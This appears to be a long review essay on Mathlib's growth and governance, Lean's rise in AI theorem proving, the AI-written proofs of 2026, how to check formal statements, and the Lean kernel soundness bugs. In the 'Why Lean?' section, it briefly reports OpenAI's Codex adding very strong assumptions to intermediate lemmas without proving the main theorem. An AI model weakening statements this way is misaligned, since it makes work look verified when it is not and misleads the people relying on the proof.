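Wieser also considered keeping the old rules and choosing carefully which parent each class should contain whole, but this can't work in general. If eight classes sit at the corners of a cube, with inheritance along the edges, every choice leaves at least one face where the two inheritance routes give different results. Wieser notes that Isabelle doesn't have this problem because its types cannot depend on such records. Mathematical Components avoided it, apparently by luck, because the tool that generates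 its hierarchy uses a flat layout.

In the paper, the mathlib Community explained how to choose a class's components so that the two routes in a diamond agree. Wieser showed that the routes can disagree even when the components are identical, depending on how Lean stores them.

### Maintaining a library ten times the size

In the paper, the mathlib Community did not consider their library particularly large. The comparison below combines their figures with those of Baanen and colleagues, who may have counted differently, so only the large changes are meaningful.

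| Library | Lines in 2019 | Lines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib / Mathlib | 140,000 | 1.9 million |
| Isabelle's archive of contributed proofs | 2.3 million | 4.8 million |
| Mizar | 3.1 million | 3.7 million |
| Mathematical Components | 110,000 | 150,000 |

Some of the paper's comparisons have stayed accurate longer than its numbers. It called analysis one of mathlib's weaker areas and praised Isabelle's automation. In 2025 Baanen and colleagues still called that automation very powerful and wrote that Isabelle's archive had the strongest library of complex analysis.

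The number of contributors rose from 73 in December 2019 to 772 in July 2026, according to official statistics quoted in *Formalization of non-Archimedean functional analysis 1*. By then Mathlib had 281,979 theorems and 133,810 definitions. The number of maintainers grew much more slowly, from eleven to around 30 in 2025. Michael Rothgang, who wrote *Growing Mathlib* with Baanen and colleagues, put it at 26, among 53 reviewers in total, in slides for a seminar in Bonn.

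Mathlib has added reviewers since the paper. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib reviewers* page, they are experienced contributors who check proposed changes and recommend them to the maintainers. Baanen and colleagues compare the reviewers to a journal's referees and the maintainers to its editors. Over the preceding year, a reviewer had approved about one in three accepted changes before a maintainer did. Even so, about 1,500 proposals were open in 2025.

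Software does more of the routine work than it did in 2020. Automatic checks cover style, outdated commands and proofs that are likely to break, and a tool by Carneiro called `shake` finds unnecessary imports. When somebody renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning that gives the new one. A web page sorts open proposals by status and shows how long each has waited for review. Expert reviewers still have to judge whether a new definition suits the rest of the library.

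The paper's remark that mathlib had no central organisation is now out of date. In October 2022 the community gained an admin team, chosen through an election among the maintainers (Macbeth 2022, *New teams*). Carneiro was one of its first eight members, along with Avigad, de Moura and Lewis. Carneiro also appears on the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, but that page is undated, so the Reservoir listing from early 2026 is better evidence that he is still a maintainer.

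## Mathlib and the rise of Lean in AI theorem proving, 2020 to 2026

"The Lean Mathematical Library" describes a library for people who write proofs themselves and contains no forecast about AI. As of 2026, the longest Lean proofs come from AI systems, and two of these proofs have more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. Whether Mathlib helped bring this about depends on what a library provides to AI provers, which are programs that write proofs for a proof assistant to check.

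### What a library gives an AI prover

Mathlib provides training examples for AI theorem provers. A proof in the library records the tactics used and their order, and a language model can learn from many such proofs to suggest the next step in a new one. A prover can also cite results already in Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

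Definitions matter just as much, because a prover can't work on a problem that can't be stated in Lean. In *sloplib*, a chat discussion that February, Buzzard (2026) pointed out that AI was solving problems posed by Paul Erdős in Lean but could not work on the Langlands program, a network of deep conjectures in number theory, because Lean lacked the definitions.

Lean accepts or rejects each attempted proof, so developers can let a model try millions of proofs and reward the ones that pass, with no person grading them. Any proof assistant can check proofs this way, but the model also needs statements to prove, and writing those statements requires a library's definitions.

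### From HOL Light and Metamath to Lean

The first well-known AI theorem-proving systems used proof assistants other than Lean. In 2019 Kshitij Bansal and colleagues at Google released HOList, a training environment for HOL Light, and Kaiyu Yang and Jia Deng released CoqGym, with about 71,000 human-written proofs from Coq projects. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-f, on Metamath, which Carneiro had worked on before Lean. GPT-f found some proofs shorter than the existing ones, and the Metamath community added them to its library.

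Jesse Michael Han, Jason Rute and colleagues, including Polu, brought the method to Lean in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), known as PACT. Mathlib contained too few tactic steps to train a large model, which would soon memorise them. However, Lean turns every finished proof into a long expression for the kernel, with each lemma and intermediate step written out. The researchers used these expressions to create extra training tasks, such as filling in a missing piece of a proof or predicting which lemma comes next. They trained the model on these alongside its main task of suggesting tactics. To prove a theorem, the model proposed several tactics, Lean ran them, and a search program continued from the most promising results. On mathlib theorems kept out of the training data, the extra tasks raised the success rate from 32 to 48 per cent.

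LeanDojo (2023), by Yang and colleagues, made research on AI theorem proving in Lean much easier to start. It provided free tools for extracting data from Lean and running proofs in it, with a dataset of 98,734 theorems and proofs from mathlib. Its prover looked up relevant lemmas in the library before suggesting a tactic.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025, depended much less on human proofs:

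1. The developers trained a language model on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 tactic steps from Mathlib.
2. A second model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many were variants or mistranslations, but even a wrong translation can be a useful exercise.
3. The prover searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and learned from the ones that Lean accepted.
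4. For a very hard problem, the system generated many variants of it and trained on those too.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. Mathlib was PACT's main source of proofs. AlphaProof used it mainly as a starting point and then produced most of its own examples, though it still relied on Mathlib for definitions and lemmas.

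Macbeth (2025) noted in slides that few AI-written proofs used a style with a small number of steps, each a call to a powerful tactic. Such proofs are hard for people to write but easy to read. One of the neglected Mathlib tactics was `positivity`, which Carneiro and Macbeth wrote in 2022 to prove that an expression is positive or nonnegative. Macbeth suggested that some of these tactics might be too new.

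### Why Lean?

Some users say they use Lean because of Mathlib. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor calls the body of mathematics already in Mathlib "the main reason I use Lean". This is good evidence about mathematicians who now check papers with AI, but not about why the developers of PACT or AlphaProof chose Lean.

The paper's emphasis on one connected hierarchy may be more relevant to Lean's rise in AI theorem proving than Mathlib's size. Size alone can't explain that rise, since Isabelle's archive and Mizar's library were both still larger in 2025. In the February discussion, Ruben Van de Velde said that Mathlib's advantage lay in having a single formal version of "real numbers" or "group". Shreyas Srinivas contrasted this with Isabelle's archive, where a user may find several slightly different definitions of the same thing. For a model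 trained on Mathlib, a lemma about groups should work wherever groups appear.

Srinivas also described an experiment with OpenAI's Codex on a famous theorem about distributed computing, well outside Mathlib's usual subjects. Codex handled the definitions smoothly, but then began adding very strong assumptions to intermediate lemmas and never proved the main theorem. This fits the idea that provers do better on subjects close to those Mathlib covers, but it was a single late-night attempt of under three hours, and the models have improved a great deal since.

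Other factors may also help explain Lean's rise in AI theorem proving. Lean 4 is a fast general-purpose programming language, which is convenient for AI developers. But PACT used Lean 3, so Lean 4's features can't account for AI researchers' first move to Lean. Lean also had an unusual number of mathematicians among its users, who could judge results and suggest problems. Their influence is hard to separate from Mathlib's, since many of them came to Lean to build it.

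Funding probably strengthened Lean's lead without creating it, because most of the money came later. In 2025 a fund for AI in mathematics gave out $18 million, and 14 of its projects involved Lean. Lean also benefited from a $10 million gift from Alex Gerko, the founder of a trading firm. Imitation must have helped Lean as well, because after LeanDojo new groups could reuse existing tools and compare their results with earlier ones.

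Lean's lead was still not assured in 2021. A year after PACT, one of its co-authors, Yuhuai Wu, led a study using language models to translate competition problems into Isabelle. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported that AI had written 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, in a proof assistant based on set theory. Hales quotes Urban's prediction that autoformalization would become easy that year "regardless of which proof assistant is used". A good AI system can therefore now formalize mathematics without Mathlib. Mathlib was probably a major reason why Lean took the lead, but nobody has trained the same prover on several libraries to measure how much each one helps.

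### The proofs of 2026

Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In March 2026 the company Math Inc., which Han had co-founded, announced an AI-written proof of the corresponding result in 24 dimensions. It also had about 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. That proof had 13 million lines, while all of Mathlib had 2.5 million. The cuts to the 24-dimensional proof suggest that line counts are not a reliable measure of mathematical content.

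Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in the 1990s, so Anthropic's system was formalising existing mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Buzzard (2021), writing when proof assistants could already express the hypothesis, had promised "I will eat my hat" if a computer came up with a proof all by itself. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof may not meet that condition.

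Ordinary research has changed too. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested to Taylor that language models could formalise their papers, and within a month they had formalised two. Taylor had taken a Lean course the previous autumn and estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation for checking that the AI had formalised the papers correctly. More than a dozen colleagues in the same field have since verified papers this way.

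### Checking what was proved

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. In November Buzzard explained in a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), how to judge the Lean code that came with some of them. He says about 45 per cent of the papers have Lean code, but he also gives the number as 290, which would be 40 per cent. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

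Buzzard's first test is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. He gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem weaker would be more dangerous because the weaker statement could still be proved.

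About 38 of the OpenAI papers with code fail this test in a simpler way, because the code doesn't state the main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code included these main theorems, and Buzzard thinks the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

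Mathlib makes statements easier to check because people have reviewed its definitions. Someone reading the Riemann hypothesis in Lean can rely on Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function. Mathlib covers other subjects less well. One recent statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of them contain the relevant definitions. Most of the exceptional groups on the list are not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right,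 which is reasonable because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But an overly broad definition could let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

His next test is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled.

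Some mathematicians want more than a correct proof. In a post titled "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI", Asaf Karagila (2026) wrote that he had not read the Lean proof attached to one of OpenAI's set theory papers and didn't intend to.

### AI-written code and Mathlib's reviewers

Mathlib's volunteers already had a long queue of proposals to review, and AI can produce code much faster than they can check it. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allows contributors to use AI if they disclose how they used it, understand all the code and can vouch for it. As of March 2026, the community judged that AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin". When people submit such code without learning Lean, reviewing it may take more of the maintainers' time than the contribution is worth.

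Buzzard, a maintainer, had asked in February what would go wrong if AI wrote a separate, lower-quality library, which he called "sloplib". His project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem needed many results about elliptic curves, and progress was slow. He expected the AI's proofs to be correct but ten times too long and hard to maintain. Lean lacked perhaps a thousand definitions needed for the new theorems in every area of mathematics, and he thought AI might supply them in months instead of years. He stressed that he was looking for flaws in this plan, not proposing to carry it out.

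Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician running a similar project, listed the stages of formalising a theorem and asked which of them AI could never learn. He imagined some AI agents writing rough code and others shortening it, generalising it and bringing it up to Mathlib's standards. He also relayed an argument by Christian Szegedy, one of HOList's creators, that mathematics is self-correcting because people eventually fix bad definitions that cause trouble in later work, and that AI could do the same.

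Other contributors raised practical objections:

- Joseph Myers warned that the extra length would multiply. If AI makes everything ten times too long at each level, a proof that rests on n levels of earlier work could be 10ⁿ times too long.
- Rémy Degenne asked how well AI would prove theorems about its own sloppy definitions, since its successes so far had involved Mathlib's carefully designed ones.
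- Michael Rothgang said that in differential geometry the definitions are the hardest part, and that the shortage was of people to clean up nearly finished code.
- Chris Birkbeck worried that people would lose interest in doing something properly for Mathlib once a rough version existed elsewhere.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already drafted a compromise called "merely true", which thequantummilkman reproduces in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. It would be a separate library for AI-written mathematics, open to contributors with a known identity. Software would accept anything that compiled without gaps, without human review. With each new version of Lean, the managers would delete every file that no longer worked and leave the contributors' AI agents to repair and restore them. In the essay, thequantummilkman worried that large parts of the library would keep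 vanishing, and would rather keep the statements and mark the broken proofs as missing. Morrison said in February that they had never launched the library.

AI has since written enormous proofs, including one of the theorem Buzzard's project was working towards, which favours his side on one point. Taylor also reports that the quality of AI-written code improved dramatically between February and November, so the community's judgement from March may be out of date. But unlike a finished proof, which only has to compile once, Mathlib has to keep working as Lean changes. A few months is too short to show whether AI can maintain millions of lines on its own.

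Baez's *AI and formalization* (May 2026) described a dispute over companies that formalise famous results in ways people can't easily understand or use, while depriving mathematicians of the credit for being first. He wrote that the dispute "got spicy" after a post by Patrick Massot, who had made the graph of mathlib's files in 2019.

### Lean4Lean and the kernel bugs of 2026

Even a correct statement is no use if the kernel accepts false proofs. Carneiro worked on this problem before AI made it urgent. In his 2019 master's thesis he proved that Lean 3's logic is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory with some additional very large sets is consistent. Nobody found a soundness bug (one that lets the kernel accept a false theorem) in Lean 3's kernel. But Lean 4 added features to the kernel for speed, which introduced some soundness bugs, and the old external checkers stopped working.

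Carneiro's replacement was Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean 4 written in Lean. In the first version of the *Lean4Lean* paper, Carneiro (2024) wrote that hoping to do better than earlier systems was not enough and that developers needed a process to catch mistakes. He also reported that a technical lemma in his own thesis was wrong, so he downgraded some results about Lean's types to conjectures. The consistency proof still held because the thesis also gave an argument that did not use those results.

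Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib. In the published version, Carneiro (2026) reports that checking Mathlib and the libraries it depends on took about 59 minutes, against 45 for the official kernel. Because Lean is also a language for proofs, he could use it to start proving the checker correct. He has proved this for its main functions, which work out the type of an expression, simplify it, and decide whether two expressions are definitionally equal. The proof does not yet cover inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their elements, or the step that adds a new definition or theorem to those already accepted. Carneiro regards the lack of a proof for that step as the most serious gap, because a kernel is unusable without it.

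The work exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel. Lean stores a small number with each expression to record which variables it may contain. If deep nesting made this number too large, Lean reported an error but continued with zero in its place, as though the expression contained no variables. Carneiro found the bug when he tried and failed to prove this part of the code correct. The developers changed Lean to crash instead, but he considers the repair incomplete because his proof still has to assume something about the code that is not strictly true.

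AI has since made such bugs easier to find. On 22 July 2026 the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, which the kernel accepted even though it was false. Kiran Gopinathan traced the cause and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

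The kernel failed to check some of the information in definitions of nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The fix added the missing check. This bug was more serious than Hulin's because it also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. In 2024 Carneiro had listed nested inductive types among the features that kept his consistency proof from applying to Lean 4, and his verification of Lean4Lean had not yet covered them either.

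The independent checker nanoda, written in Rust, was a better defence because the bug did not affect it. But nanoda had recently had a different bug, and Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both bugs, so Lean's developers told users to update both programs. Lean4Lean offers less protection of this kind because, according to Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* page, it derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

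By October Lean came with four additional checkers, including nanoda and Lean4Lean, and a single command to run them all. De Moura (2026) introduced another of them, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, using Carneiro's model of Lean's type theory. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make it go wrong, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.
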